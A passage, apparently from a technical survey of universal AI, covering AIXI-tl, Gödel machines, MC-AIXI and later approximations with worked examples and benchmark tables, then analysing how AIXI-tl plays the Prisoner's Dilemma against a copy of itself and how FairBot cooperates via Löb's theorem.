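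The drawback is the additive constant cₚ, which is of the order of 10³⁰⁹ steps for a 1,000-bit proof. One could use AIXI-tl as the specification and let the algorithm look for a faster equivalent. Hutter considers this an elegant theoretical way to remove the factor 2ˡ, though with an even larger additive constant. It also helps only if a faster program exists and can be proved equivalent.

Manuel Blum showed that for some problems, every program can be replaced by a faster one. Hutter's algorithm avoids this obstacle because its speed guarantee is relative only to programs with proofs. But Peter van Emde Boas pointed out to Hutter that F cannot prove the algorithm itself correct. If F were inconsistent, process A could accept a wrong program, so a proof of correctness would also prove that F is consistent.

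Hutter suggests replacing the blind search through proofs with better theorem provers. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) estimates the time to find a proof as roughly b^D, where b is the number of choices at each step and D is the number of steps. Practical provers consider only a few promising choices, which may rule out the shortest proof. With ten choices at each step and 50 steps, a full search takes about 10⁵⁰ attempts. Considering only two choices at each step reduces this to about 10³⁰, even if the prover has to find a proof twice as long.

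### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) proposes a program that can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that searches for proofs. It begins with an ordinary problem solver and a proof searcher. Its axioms describe the hardware, the initial software, what is known about the environment, and the utility to maximise, which takes computing time into account. The searcher looks for a new program and a proof that switching to it now has higher expected utility than continuing to search. When it finds such a proof, the machine switches.

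Schmidhuber calls each switch globally optimal, assuming that the axioms are consistent, because the proof has to take all later rewrites into account, including any better ones that continued search might find. The proof shows that switching now is better than waiting, but not that the new program is the best one possible.

Schmidhuber shows how such a machine could cut AIXI-tl's set-up short. Suppose AIXI-tl is the machine's initial problem solver and pressing a lever always earns the maximum reward. The machine then loses reward for every moment it spends on set-up. If the axioms describe the lever, a short proof may show that stopping the set-up to press the lever is better. AIXI-tl on its own would have to finish the set-up first.

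The Gödel machine also searches for proofs differently. AIXI-tl lists all proofs by brute force, while the Gödel machine runs short programs that write proofs, giving more time to the shorter programs. If a 50-bit program can write a million-bit proof in 10⁷ steps, the search takes on the order of 2⁵⁰ × 10⁷ steps, or about 10²². That is a few hours at 10¹⁸ steps a second, whereas a brute-force search would have to go through about 2^1,000,000 strings.

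The gain depends on whether a short program can produce a useful proof. Schmidhuber acknowledges that the machine must ignore any improvement it cannot prove, and that in some environments it can never prove one and so keeps its initial problem solver. Someone must also supply axioms about a real environment before the machine can prove anything about it.

An agent could also test new programs instead of proving that they are better. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) shows that a search for improvements always finishes if it considers finitely many proposals and runs each for a limited time. *From Grind to Grasp* describes a similar search for a routine that saves work on a fixed set of tasks, but notes that the savings may not carry over to future tasks. Schmidhuber objects to testing because an agent has only one life and may need all of it to find out how good one way of behaving is.

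### Katayama's computable variants

Susumu Katayama's *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* keeps AIXI's sum over environments but requires every environment program to terminate in each cycle. Writing the programs in a typed lambda calculus, a simple programming language built from functions, can guarantee this. The agent can then evaluate environments one after another, with a known limit on how much the remaining ones can add. If action A is ahead by 0.01 and the remaining environments can change the difference by at most 0.001, the agent can stop and choose A. Katayama proves that a program can calculate each action's value to any chosen precision, even with no limit on the length of environment programs.

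Ties remain a problem because comparing two equal values digit by digit never ends. Katayama therefore changes each prior weight by a tiny random amount, for example less than one part in 2⁶⁴. This removes accidental ties with probability one, so the agent can find the best action exactly.

The restriction to terminating programs leaves out some computable environments. For example, because Katayama's agent is computable, an environment could run it and penalise whatever action it chooses. That environment always responds, but it cannot belong to the class the agent was built for. Katayama considers the class large enough because the real world does not have to complete an arbitrarily long computation within one cycle.

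Katayama actually compares his agent with the bounded mixture that Hutter abandoned, and he expects his agent to be more powerful even when each cycle has a deadline. He argues that it can try more programs before the deadline because no environment program has its own time limit. It also skips the longer programs whenever the shorter ones are enough to determine the action. If the deadline comes before the action is determined, the agent can choose among the actions that look best at the precision reached so far. But Katayama acknowledges that the time saved is unpredictable. The agent must still consider a number of futures that grows exponentially with the horizon and simulate the environments many times in each cycle. *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* concludes that Katayama's agent may be stronger than AIXI-tl but has the same problem with computation time.

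## Approximations that have been run

A working version of AIXI has to cut down both the mixture over all programs and the search through all possible futures. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009; journal version 2011) described the first agent to do this on an ordinary workstation. The agent, MC-AIXI, uses a mixture over simple prediction rules and samples possible futures at random.

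### Context trees

The simple rules are prediction suffix trees, which predict the next bit of the history from the bits just before it. One such tree distinguishes three contexts: the last bit was 1, the last two bits were 10, or the last two bits were 00. For each context, the tree counts the zeros and ones that have followed it so far. After a zeros and b ones, it gives another 1 the probability

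(b + ½)/(a + b + 1).

A new context starts at 1/2, and after three ones the probability of a fourth is 7/8.

MC-AIXI considers every tree that uses at most the last D bits. Like AIXI, it gives more weight to simpler hypotheses. A tree whose shape takes Γ bits to describe has weight 2^−Γ.

If D is 1, there are two trees, each with weight 1/2. The first uses no context, and the second uses the previous bit as context. Suppose the history is 0101010, and the first bit serves only as context.

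- The first tree sees three ones and three zeros in no particular context. It gives the six bits a total probability of 5/1024.
- The second tree sees three ones after zeros and three zeros after ones. It gives each group the probability 1/2 × 3/4 × 5/6 = 5/16, so the total is 25/256, or 100/1024.

The second tree now has 20 times the weight of the first. The last bit was 0, so the second tree assigns probability 7/8 to a 1, while the first still assigns it 1/2. The mixture's prediction is (1 × 1/2 + 20 × 7/8)/21 = 6/7.

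There are 5 trees at a maximum depth of 2, 26 at a depth of 3 and 677 at a depth of 4, so listing them all soon becomes impossible. Context tree weighting, a data-compression method from 1995, computes the same mixture without listing them. It stores the counts for every context in one large tree and works upwards from the longest contexts. At each shorter context it calculates

P = ½ × (probability from the counts here) + ½ × (P after looking back to a 0) × (P after looking back to a 1).

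The two halves are the weights on stopping at this context and on looking one bit further back. In the example, this gives ½ × 5/1024 + ½ × 25/256, which equals the two-tree mixture. A new bit changes the counts only along one path through the large tree, so the time per bit grows in proportion to D.

MC-AIXI encodes its actions and percepts as bits and uses a separate context tree for each bit of the percept. The action bits are part of the context, but the agent does not predict them.

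### Sampling the future

In tic-tac-toe, the agent has 9 actions and could receive any of 19,683 observations. A full search over nine cycles would cover about 10⁴⁷ futures, even without counting different rewards. MC-AIXI instead builds a partial tree of futures by repeating four steps:

1. It starts from the present and follows futures already in the tree. At each of its own turns it picks the action with the highest score (defined below), and at each of the environment's turns it draws a percept at random from the context-tree mixture.
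2. When it reaches a future that is not yet in the tree, it adds it.
3. From there it takes random actions up to the horizon and continues to draw percepts from the mixture.
4. It adds the total reward to the running average at every point it passed.

When time runs out, the agent takes the action with the highest average.

The score in step 1 is

(average reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1) + C × √(ln n / nₐ),

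where n counts the visits to this point, nₐ counts those that continued with action a, and C is a constant. Suppose C is 1, one action has an average of 0.6 after 50 visits, and another has 0.5 after 5 visits. Their scores are 0.88 and 1.40, so the next sample tries the second action. With enough samples, the averages converge to the values that a full search of the context-tree mixture would give.

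The mixture also updates its counts along each simulated future and restores them afterwards, so the search can assign value to an action for the information it reveals, as AIXI does. But the search only counts benefits that arrive within the horizon, which was between 2 and 12 cycles in the experiments. Veness and colleagues therefore also made the agent take random actions, at a rate that declined over time.

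### The test games

The agent started each game without knowing the rules. In Tiger, it chooses between two doors, one hiding gold (a reward of 10) and the other a tiger (−100). It can first listen, for a reward of −1, which reveals the tiger's position correctly 85% of the time. Extended Tiger adds a chair: the agent can hear the tiger only while sitting but must stand up to open a door. In the 4 × 4 grid, it looks for a rewarded corner without any information about its location. The opponent in tic-tac-toe moves at random. The opponent's one weakness in rock-paper-scissors is that it plays rock again after winning with rock. Kuhn poker is a betting game with three cards, and the opponent plays an equilibrium strategy.

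Veness and colleagues then switched off the random actions and measured the average reward over 5,000 cycles. The last column of the table gives the optimum where they report it or where it is easy to calculate from the rules.

| Game | Cycles of experience | Samples per action | Average reward | Optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional maze | 5,000 | 250 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 500 | 1.28 | |
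| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 1.12 | 1.08 |
| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 3.97 | |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 500 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 500,000 | 2,500 | 0.60 | |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 5,000 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.06 | 0.056 |

In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the best plan is to play scissors until the opponent wins with rock, then play paper. The scissors rounds earn nothing on average, and it takes an average of three before the opponent wins with rock, so the agent gains an average of 1 every four rounds. The Tiger score is slightly above the optimum because luck affects an average over 5,000 cycles. Veness and colleagues report near-optimal play in all eight games, with at most 13 seconds of search per action.

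Most of these games require little planning. When Veness and colleagues replaced the tree search with a planner that only averages random continuations of each first action, six of the eight scores changed by at most 0.03. The main exception was Extended Tiger, where the average score fell from 3.97 to −0.97. Learning an accurate model was usually harder than planning, and took five million cycles for a poker game with three cards. *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2010) describes an earlier version of the agent that used a single context tree for all the percept bits. It needed a million cycles for rock-paper-scissors, a hundred times as many as the later version.

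The ninth game was a version of Pacman with about 10⁶⁰ possible states and no known optimum. The agent could see nearby walls, see ghosts and food only in a direct line of sight, and smell food a few squares away. Its score rose with experience and search time. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill.

### What MC-AIXI keeps

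Veness and colleagues prove that MC-AIXI's mixture learns any environment in which the next percept depends, by a fixed rule, on a limited number of recent cycles, if D is large enough. This class is broad by the standards of applied work but far from universal. A cycle of Pacman takes 26 bits, so a context of 96 bits covers less than four cycles, and anything earlier has no effect on the predictions. An environment that rewards the agent for predicting the digits of π has a short program, so AIXI would learn it, but a context tree would predict the digits no better than it would predict coin tosses. Veness and colleagues add that the agent could not realistically cope with images or sound.

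MC-AIXI also has no guarantee comparable to AIXI-tl's. Its value estimates are averages over samples from a learned model, so they can be too high, and no proof rules this out. Its design is closer to the bounded mixture that Hutter abandoned, but with context trees instead of short programs.

### Richer hypothesis classes

A context tree makes predictions from the last few bits of the history, but the same method works with the answers to any yes-or-no questions about it. Yang-Zhao, Wang and Ng (2022) used this to build the agent Φ-AIXI-CTW in *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions*. They gave it 1,489 such questions, for instance about the recent infection rate in part of a population, and a procedure for selecting those that help predict rewards.

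In their main test, Yang-Zhao and colleagues had the agent control a simulated epidemic on a network of 1,133 people. In each cycle the agent could vaccinate or quarantine part of the network, or do nothing. It lost reward for each measure and each positive test, and received a bonus for ending the epidemic. When vaccines were weak, the agent quarantined people almost constantly and ended the epidemic quickly. When vaccines were stronger, it mostly vaccinated, but it never learned that a third dose has no effect. They explain that the 1,489 questions did not contain enough information to detect this. More experience would not have helped, because the agent's class of hypotheses did not include the right one.

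*Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents* (Yang-Zhao, Ng and Hutter, 2023) describes an agent, DynamicHedgeAIXI, to which a person can add models while it runs. A new model has no record from which to set a fair weight, so the agent treats it as if it had so far predicted exactly as well as the agent itself. If a new model has an initial weight of 1/2 and the old models have a total weight of 1, the new model's share is one third. If it then gives each of the next five rewards twice the probability that the old models give, its share rises to 16/17. In the epidemic task, the agent adapted quickly to useful new models. It can do about as well as the best models it receives, so its generality depends on the person who supplies them.

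### A universal agent without a model of the world

All these agents predict percepts and then search for a good plan. Most practical reinforcement learning skips predicting percepts and learns directly how much reward each action brings. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, February 2026) describes AIQI, the first agent of this kind with a proof of near-optimality in general environments.

AIQI predicts its own return, the discounted sum of its rewards over the next H cycles, rounded to one of a fixed number of levels. Each hypothesis assigns a probability to each possible return, given the history and the next action. AIQI weights the hypotheses by how well they predicted past returns. Since it knows a return only H cycles later, it records returns at intervals of at least H cycles. It usually takes the action with the highest expected return, but with a small fixed probability it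 acts at random.

Kim and Lee prove that AIQI can be strongly asymptotically ε-optimal, which means that in every environment of its class, its value eventually stays within ε of the best value still possible. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* mentions a conjecture that AIXI has a property of this kind. But Kim and Lee cite a 2011 theorem by Lattimore and Hutter that no deterministic policy, including AIXI's, meets the condition when ε is below 1/4. Random actions would help in the earlier example, where AIXI with a short horizon keeps taking action A for a reward of 0.5 and never learns that B gives 1. An agent that acts at random 1% of the time soon discovers B, and if it then prefers B, its reward averages 0.9975 per cycle. As with BayesExp, the guarantee does not protect an agent from an inescapable trap, and random actions can lead into one.

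AIQI keeps a form of universality but is no more computable than AIXI. Its returns depend on its own policy, so its hypothesis class must contain a correct prediction of its own future behaviour. Kim and Lee meet this grain-of-truth condition with a reflective oracle, which is not computable. They also ran experiments with a computable approximation, which the proof does not cover.

AIQI resembles AIXI-tl, whose candidates also estimate their own future reward. AIXI-tl requires a proof that an estimate is never too high, whereas AIQI compares its estimates with the returns it receives. AIQI therefore needs no theorem prover, but its early estimates can be much too high or much too low.

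### Networks that imitate a mixture

A neural network can learn to imitate a mixture without calculating the mixture's weights. The training procedure repeatedly samples an environment from the prior, runs it, and trains the network to predict the percepts. If 80% of the training runs that begin with a certain history continue with a 0, the network minimises its logarithmic loss by giving 0 a probability of 0.8, which is also the mixture's prediction. Training replaces the explicit weighing of hypotheses, and each later prediction needs only one pass through the network.

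Genewein and colleagues, citing a 2024 paper by Grau-Moya and colleagues, say this method could in principle reach the universal limit. They suggest that training a large language model on internet text can be seen as a limited version of it. Following AIXI's design would then mean adding explicit search and planning. They leave open how far present AI agents do this.

Nobody can train a network on the full universal mixture, because many of its programs are too slow to run and some never finish. A low training loss does not show that a network is close to the mixture. Suwandi points out that closeness depends on the difference between the network's loss and the ideal mixture's, averaged over the whole training distribution. No program can calculate the ideal loss for the universal mixture. A network with a limited context also has some error that further training cannot remove.

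### From prediction error to lost reward

A network with a very small average error may still fail in the situations that matter to an agent. Suppose the training data contain no case of anyone pulling a certain lever, and the network happens to predict a large reward for pulling it. The training loss does not penalise this mistake, so an agent that plans with the network will pull the lever. AIXI-tl would reject a candidate that counted the imaginary reward, because the candidate's claimed value would be too high to prove.

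Suwandi's paper of October 2026 measures how much damage such errors can do. Let η be the network's average excess loss in bits per training episode, w the prior weight of the true environment, and κ the largest factor by which the agent's new policy makes any situation more common than it was in training. Suwandi proves that the expected squared prediction errors in the true environment add up to at most

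2 ln 2 · (log₂(1/w) + κη/w).

The first term comes from having to learn which environment is the true one, and it applies even to the ideal mixture. The second comes from approximation. Suppose η is 0.001 and w is 2⁻¹⁰, or about 1/1,000. All of the network's excess loss may fall on this one environment, where it would come to about one bit per episode. If the policy stays the same, κ is 1 and the bound is about 15. If the new policy always takes an action that the training policy took once in 100 episodes, κ is 100 and the bound rises to about 156.

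The two kinds of rarity do not always multiply. If nothing in the history distinguishes the true environment from the others, its low prior weight does not increase the penalty, because training in the other environments has already tested the same predictions. But Suwandi also proves that with one fixed universal mixture, the penalty can be of the order of κ · η · 2^K in infinitely many computable environments, where K is the length of the environment's shortest program. Even a computable predictor can incur this penalty.

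For rewards, Suwandi bounds the error in a policy's predicted value. If total reward lies between 0 and 1, the error is at most

δ + √(½ ln 2 · c · η),

where c is any chosen limit on how much more common a situation may become, and δ is the probability that the policy enters a situation beyond that limit. With η = 0.001, c = 10 and δ = 0.02, the error is at most about 0.08. An agent that picks the policy with the highest predicted value then loses at most about 0.16, provided that the same bound holds for the best policy as well. Suwandi shows that neither term can be dropped in general.

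These guarantees about an approximation to AIXI apply to any predictor that meets their conditions, including a neural network, but nobody has established the required η for a deployed model. They also bound errors in both directions, so a value estimate can still be too high, which AIXI-tl rules out.

### Does more compute lead towards AIXI?

Genewein and colleagues describe AIXI as an upper limit that increasingly powerful AI systems can approach. They note that some algorithms approximate AIXI and are guaranteed to improve with more compute. They concede that brute-force versions need very rapidly growing resources for steady gains in intelligence, and that AIXI's theory has not been the main driver of modern AI. They also note that because AIXI is a learning algorithm, it should be compared with a network's whole training process, or a trained network should be compared with AIXI after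 it has received the same training data. A specialised network may still do better on a narrow set of tasks.

MC-AIXI supports part of this view, since its design follows AIXI's equation closely and its play improved with more search and experience. But extra search brings it closer to the best plan for a mixture of context trees, which is not the plan AIXI would choose. No amount of compute will let it predict the digits of π unless its hypothesis class grows too. The epidemic agent had the same limitation with its third doses.

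Even when the method converges to AIXI, its performance may not improve steadily. Suppose a program approximates the values of two actions from below, and the true values are 0.6 for A and 0.9 for B. Early estimates might be 0.2 and 0.3, so the program picks B. With more time, the estimate for A may reach 0.6 while B's is still 0.3, and the program switches to the worse action until B's estimate exceeds 0.6. Extra compute raises the value the program can guarantee, but its actual performance can fall for a while.

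Under Suwandi's bounds, η would have to be about one billionth of a bit to keep the penalty term small in the worst case for an environment with a 30-bit program, even with no change of policy. This does not refute Genewein and colleagues, because the Legg-Hutter measure is a weighted average over environments, and a predictor can fail completely in many rare environments and still score close to AIXI. For the same reason, a high score would be weak evidence of how an agent behaves in one particular complex world, such as ours.

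No program can calculate the Legg-Hutter score exactly, so nobody can measure how far present systems are from AIXI. Rising benchmark results are equally consistent with these systems approaching AIXI and with their approaching some lower limit, as MC-AIXI did.

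## A Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy

MC-AIXI played poker and rock-paper-scissors against opponents that followed rules much simpler than the agent itself. A copy of the agent is harder to model, because predicting it seems to require running the whole agent inside one of its own hypotheses. In 2003 Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that AIXI-tl fails in such situations, although people find them easy.

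The game is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect, and the agent receives the following reward:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 5 | 1 |

Defecting gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other player does, 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) notes that standard game theory therefore predicts and recommends defection when the players meet only once. Two players who follow this advice get 1 each, although they could have got 3 each by cooperating.

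Two identical deterministic programs with the same information always make the same choice, so the outcomes worth 5 and 0 cannot occur. Mutual cooperation is the better of the two remaining outcomes. People disagree about whether this gives such an agent a reason to cooperate.

### The dispute on the AGI mailing list

Yudkowsky told the AGI (artificial general intelligence) mailing list that he had a challenge AIXI-tl could not meet. He said the challenge was fair and physically possible, resembled important real situations, and measured success only by reward.

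Shane Legg guessed that it involved Gödel's theorem, with rewards for judging correctly whether certain unprovable statements are true. Yudkowsky replied that he had something different in mind, and that AIXI-tl would probably do better than people at Legg's task. A formal system can prove that if it is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true. People who go further and accept the sentence are relying on the experience that nobody has yet found a contradiction in the system. AIXI-tl could learn from experience too, since every wrong answer would reduce its reward.

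Yudkowsky's own objection concerned what he called "Golden correlations", the links between the decisions of similar minds. Years later, readers summarised the challenge as a Prisoner's Dilemma against a mirror image, in which AIXI-tl defects because it doesn't recognise the symmetry. This summary is second-hand, and one person who repeated it admitted not fully understanding the argument. But it fits Yudkowsky's messages, in which he applied the same idea to a Prisoner's Dilemma between similar minds.

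Yudkowsky (2003), in *Re: Status of Superrationality*, a message to another list that May, stated the principle as the Golden Law. Its descriptive half is that identical or sufficiently similar decision processes give identical or correlated outputs, however far apart they run. Its prescriptive half is that an agent should choose as if it controlled the output of the mathematical object that represents its decision process, and not only its physical body. The law doesn't require altruism, since a selfish agent facing its copy compares 3 for mutual cooperation with 1 for mutual defection and cooperates.

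The law also covers imperfect copies. Suppose the other player makes the same choice as the agent with probability q, whichever choice that is. Cooperating then has an expected payoff of 3q, and defecting has an expected payoff of q + 5(1 − q), so cooperating is better when q is above 5/7, or about 71%.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer on the AGI list, pointed out that game theorists do not generally accept superrationality, Douglas Hofstadter's earlier version of this idea. The cryptographer Hal Finney made a similar point in the exchange that May, comparing the game to Newcomb's paradox. In that puzzle, a reliable predictor has put a large sum in a closed box only if it expects you to leave a second, smaller sum alone. People who take only the closed box end up richer, but the money is already in place, so taking both boxes always adds the smaller sum. Finney thought most game theorists would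 likewise call cooperating with a copy irrational, even though the players who do it earn more. Yudkowsky agreed that this was the consensus but rejected it.

Yudkowsky later turned the principle into a formal proposal in *Timeless Decision Theory*. The paper extends the causal diagrams of ordinary decision theory to represent uncertainty about correlated computations, and represents the decision-maker as one such computation. The resulting agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem and cooperates in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma.

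Ben Goertzel, who was developing an AI system called Novamente, was the main sceptic on the AGI list. When Yudkowsky said that people can easily solve some physically possible problems that AIXI cannot solve even in principle, Goertzel answered, "I don't see this, nor do I believe it". Yudkowsky then proposed AIXI as a test for developers. Its definition is complete, so nobody can answer an objection by promising a future feature. He argued that a developer who cannot find AIXI's flaws is not ready to build a powerful AI. Goertzel replied that he had not thought very hard about AIXI, and that missing a flaw in it would be little evidence about Novamente, which his team understood far better. This is a reasonable reply to the proposed test, but it doesn't settle what AIXI-tl would do in the game.

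### Where the copy stands

Suppose two copies of AIXI-tl play the Prisoner's Dilemma against each other. They have the same limits l, t and lₚ, the same universal machine and the same rule for breaking ties. Each agent's percept is the other's action and its own reward. The first agent's environment consists of the second agent and the rules of the game.

A program can compute this environment by running AIXI-tl on the second agent's history. The program is short because it adds only the rules of the game to AIXI-tl's own short program. The copy therefore belongs to the universal mixture ξ, but AIXI's class is not guaranteed to contain a copy of AIXI.

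The program is also very slow, taking about 2ˡ · t steps per cycle after the set-up. If the limits applied to hypotheses, as in Yudkowsky's reference entry, the copy would not count. In Hutter's algorithm, the copy counts towards every candidate's true value, but no candidate can run it. With l = 100, simulating the copy step by step would take about 10³⁰ times as long as a candidate has.

A candidate might still prove something about the copy without running it. For example, it takes only a few lines to prove that two identical deterministic programs give identical outputs on identical inputs, however long they run. But this does not help a candidate that cooperates. A candidate p's value assumes that p takes over the agent's choices, but the environment program still contains AIXI-tl, not p, and the copy's current move depends only on the history so far. In the last round, defecting therefore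 earns p more than cooperating, by 2 if the copy cooperates and by 1 if it defects, so an exact model of the copy gives AIXI-tl a reason to defect.

The need for proofs also favors defection. Suppose no candidate can work out the copy's move in time, but candidates can prove that the environment fits the history and that there will be one more round. A candidate that defects can then count a guaranteed reward of 1 from this environment, while one that cooperates can count nothing because its reward may be 0.

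A defecting candidate also cannot get the highest claimed value by proving that the copy will cooperate. If it did, AIXI-tl would defect and so would the copy, making the proved statement false. This cannot happen if the logical system proves only true statements.

Cooperation can come from a much simpler hypothesis. An environment in AIXI's model reads the agent's action before it prints the percept, so a very short program can reward the agent as if the other player always made the same choice. This mirror hypothesis contains no model of AIXI-tl or of copies, and it misdescribes the game, since the other player does not wait for the agent's move. But its predictions are correct whenever the agent plays its copy. The program is also fast, so candidates can easily include it in their claims. AIXI can use the mirror hypothesis in the same way, even though its hypothesis class may not contain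 its copy.

### One round

Let m be the share of the mixture's weight that belongs to the mirror hypothesis. Suppose that in the remaining hypotheses the other player's move does not depend on the agent's, and that together they predict cooperation with probability c. Then the values are

cooperate: 3m + 3c(1 − m)

defect: m + (1 + 4c)(1 − m).

Subtracting the second from the first gives 2m − (1 + c)(1 − m), so cooperating is better when

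m > (1 + c)/(3 + c).

If c is 0.5, m must exceed 3/7, or about 0.43. This agrees with the Golden Law, because when m is 3/7, the other player matches the agent's choice with probability 3/7 + ½ × 4/7 = 5/7. The threshold for m ranges from 1/3 when c is 0 to 1/2 when c is 1.

AIXI can thus do the same calculation as an agent that follows the Golden Law. That agent infers the correlation between the players' choices from the fact that both run the same program, while AIXI treats it as a hypothesis about the outside world. In a single round, AIXI can judge that hypothesis only from its prior and what it has learned in other situations.

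A small change in the prior can therefore change the outcome. Suppose the agent has already learned the rules from earlier history, and only three programs matter: the mirror, "always cooperates" and "always defects". If all three have the same length, m is 1/3 and c is 1/2, so AIXI defects. If the mirror program is one bit shorter, it has twice the weight of each of the others, so m rises to 1/2 and AIXI cooperates. A program's length can easily differ by one bit between universal machines. Leike and Hutter showed that AIXI's performance depends on the choice of machine, and here that choice determines whether two identical agents earn 3 or 1 each.

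The three-program example also leaves out the hypothesis that the other player always does the opposite of what the agent does. The program for this is about as short as the mirror program. Under this hypothesis, cooperating earns 0 and defecting earns 5, so it favours defecting by 5, whereas the mirror hypothesis favours cooperating by only 2. If the two have equal weight, AIXI defects whatever m is. To cooperate in a single round, AIXI therefore needs some earlier evidence that players of this kind behave alike.

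### Many rounds

Repeated play provides such evidence. In the first round both agents have an empty history, so they choose the same action and receive the same percept. Their histories therefore stay identical, and they choose the same action in every later round. The first round rules out the hypothesis that the other player does the opposite. The mirror hypothesis predicts every move correctly and with certainty, so its share of the weight never falls.

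The mirror hypothesis's share may not rise either. Suppose only two hypotheses remain, the mirror with a share of 0.1 and "always defects" with 0.9. With a horizon of one round, AIXI cooperates only if the mirror's share is above 1/3, so it defects, and so does its copy. Both hypotheses predicted the copy's defection, so the shares remain 0.1 and 0.9, and the two agents each earn 1 per round forever when they could each earn 3 by cooperating.

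A longer horizon can lead the agents to explore. Over h rounds, defecting throughout is worth h. Cooperating in the first round is worth 3h if the mirror hypothesis is true. If it is false, the agent earns nothing in that round and then 1 in each of the others. Cooperating first is better when

m > 1/(2h + 1).

With m = 0.1, the experiment becomes worthwhile at a horizon of five rounds, where its value is 5.1, compared with 5 for defecting throughout. The copy reaches the same conclusion in the same round, so each agent sees the other cooperate. This rules out "always defects", and both go on cooperating.

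A dogmatic prior can prevent this by making AIXI expect a reward of 0 forever after a single act of cooperation, so that it never tries cooperating.

Optimistic errors are easier to correct. Suppose the mirror hypothesis has a share of 0.2 and "always cooperates" has 0.8. With a horizon of one round, AIXI defects in the hope of earning 5. Its copy defects too, so both earn 1 and only the mirror hypothesis remains. From the next round on, the agents cooperate. By contrast, an agent that defects because it expects defection learns nothing when its copy does the same.

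Random exploration, which helps agents such as AIQI in other settings, may do harm here. If each copy draws its own random numbers, an agent that cooperates at random will usually find that the other player defects in that round. The first mismatch rules out the exact mirror hypothesis. The agent also gathers evidence that its experiments don't affect the other player, which is true of the experiments but not of its deliberate choices. If both copies use the same random numbers, their experiments always match, which is evidence for the mirror hypothesis. Each unpredictable move halves the weight of a hypothesis that can only guess it, so twenty such moves raise the mirror hypothesis's relative weight by a factor of about a million.

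Repetition also allows a more familiar kind of cooperation, in which each player cooperates because the other would punish defection later. But repetition doesn't guarantee cooperation. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* points out that the infinitely repeated game has stable outcomes in which both players always cooperate, both always defect, or one always cooperates while the other cooperates 70% of the time. Two identical deterministic agents can't reach the unequal outcome, but they can reach either of the others.

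Yudkowsky was right that AIXI-tl has no built-in way to recognise a copy of itself, but this does not mean it must defect. With a suitable prior or a helpful history, it cooperates without needing to recognise the copy. The grain-of-truth problem is the more general question of whether agents can give non-zero prior probability to what their equals do.

### Is the game hand-picked?

In a later online discussion of Yudkowsky's argument, one critic objected to judging minds by a few hand-picked games, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's problem. The critic argued that for every game that makes some feature of an agent look desirable, another makes the same feature useless or harmful. Another participant replied that the Prisoner's Dilemma is not cherry-picked, since it is the standard introduction to problems of cooperation, and that a decision theory should pay particular attention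 to critical cases.

The critic's general point is correct. If two players earn a reward only when they choose different actions, two identical deterministic agents will always fail, even if they recognise each other. It is also easy to build an environment that punishes one particular agent, and poor performance there is weak evidence about the agent's quality.

A game against a copy is fairer than that, because the payoffs depend only on the players' actions and a tournament organiser could make every entrant play its own copy. In such a tournament, a program that always cooperates earns 3 per round, while AIXI-tl earns 1 if it always defects.

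This result would not contradict Hutter's theorem about AIXI-tl. The theorem compares claims about how well different programs would do in the same situation, but in the tournament each program faces a different opponent, its own copy. The program that always cooperates would earn 0 against a defecting AIXI-tl. AIXI's optimality under ξ has the same limitation, because it compares the agent with other policies in a fixed set of environments that do not change with the policy. How much this limitation matters depends on how often an agent will meet copies of itself, which would be rare for a unique machine and common for software that many people run at once.

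### Cooperation by proof

Two programs can cooperate reliably, even in a single round, if each can read the other's code. AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), an interview with a researcher in this field, describes the setup. Each participant submits a program, which receives the other program's text and then cooperates or defects. It can use that text in any way, such as cooperating only if the fifth character is an "a".

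Daniel Filan, the interviewer, recalls a tournament in which many programs cooperated with any opponent whose text contained a string meaning "I will cooperate with you". This is unsafe, because a program can contain the string and still defect. A stricter rule is to cooperate only with programs whose text is identical to one's own. *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014) calls a program of this kind CliqueBot and traces the idea of program equilibrium to a 2004 paper by Moshe Tennenholtz. Nobody can exploit CliqueBot, but it is fragile. If two people write the same program and one adds a blank line, the programs defect against each other.

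A program could simulate its opponent to judge it by what it does rather than how its author wrote it. But if both programs do this, each simulation contains a further simulation, and neither program ever reaches a decision.

Programs can avoid this regress by using proofs. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) constructs programs that cooperate without having identical code and never cooperate with an opponent that defects. The simplest, FairBot, searches a formal system F, such as Peano arithmetic, for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. FairBot cannot be exploited as long as F proves only true statements.

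It is less obvious what happens when two FairBots meet. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so mutual defection looks just as consistent as mutual cooperation. Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955, settles the matter. It states:

If F proves "if F proves P, then P", then F proves P.

Let P be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. Suppose F proves P. Then F also proves that each FairBot cooperates, so each finds a proof that the other cooperates, and both cooperate. So if F proves P, then P is true, and F can prove this implication. By Löb's theorem, F therefore proves P. Both FairBots find the proof and cooperate without running each other.

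The theorem itself rests on a self-referring sentence S, which F can prove equivalent to "if F proves S, then P".

1. Suppose F proves S. Then F also proves "if F proves S, then P".
2. F can check its own proofs, so it also proves that it proves S. Combining this with step 1, F proves P.
3. By the theorem's assumption, P is then true. So if F proves S, then P.
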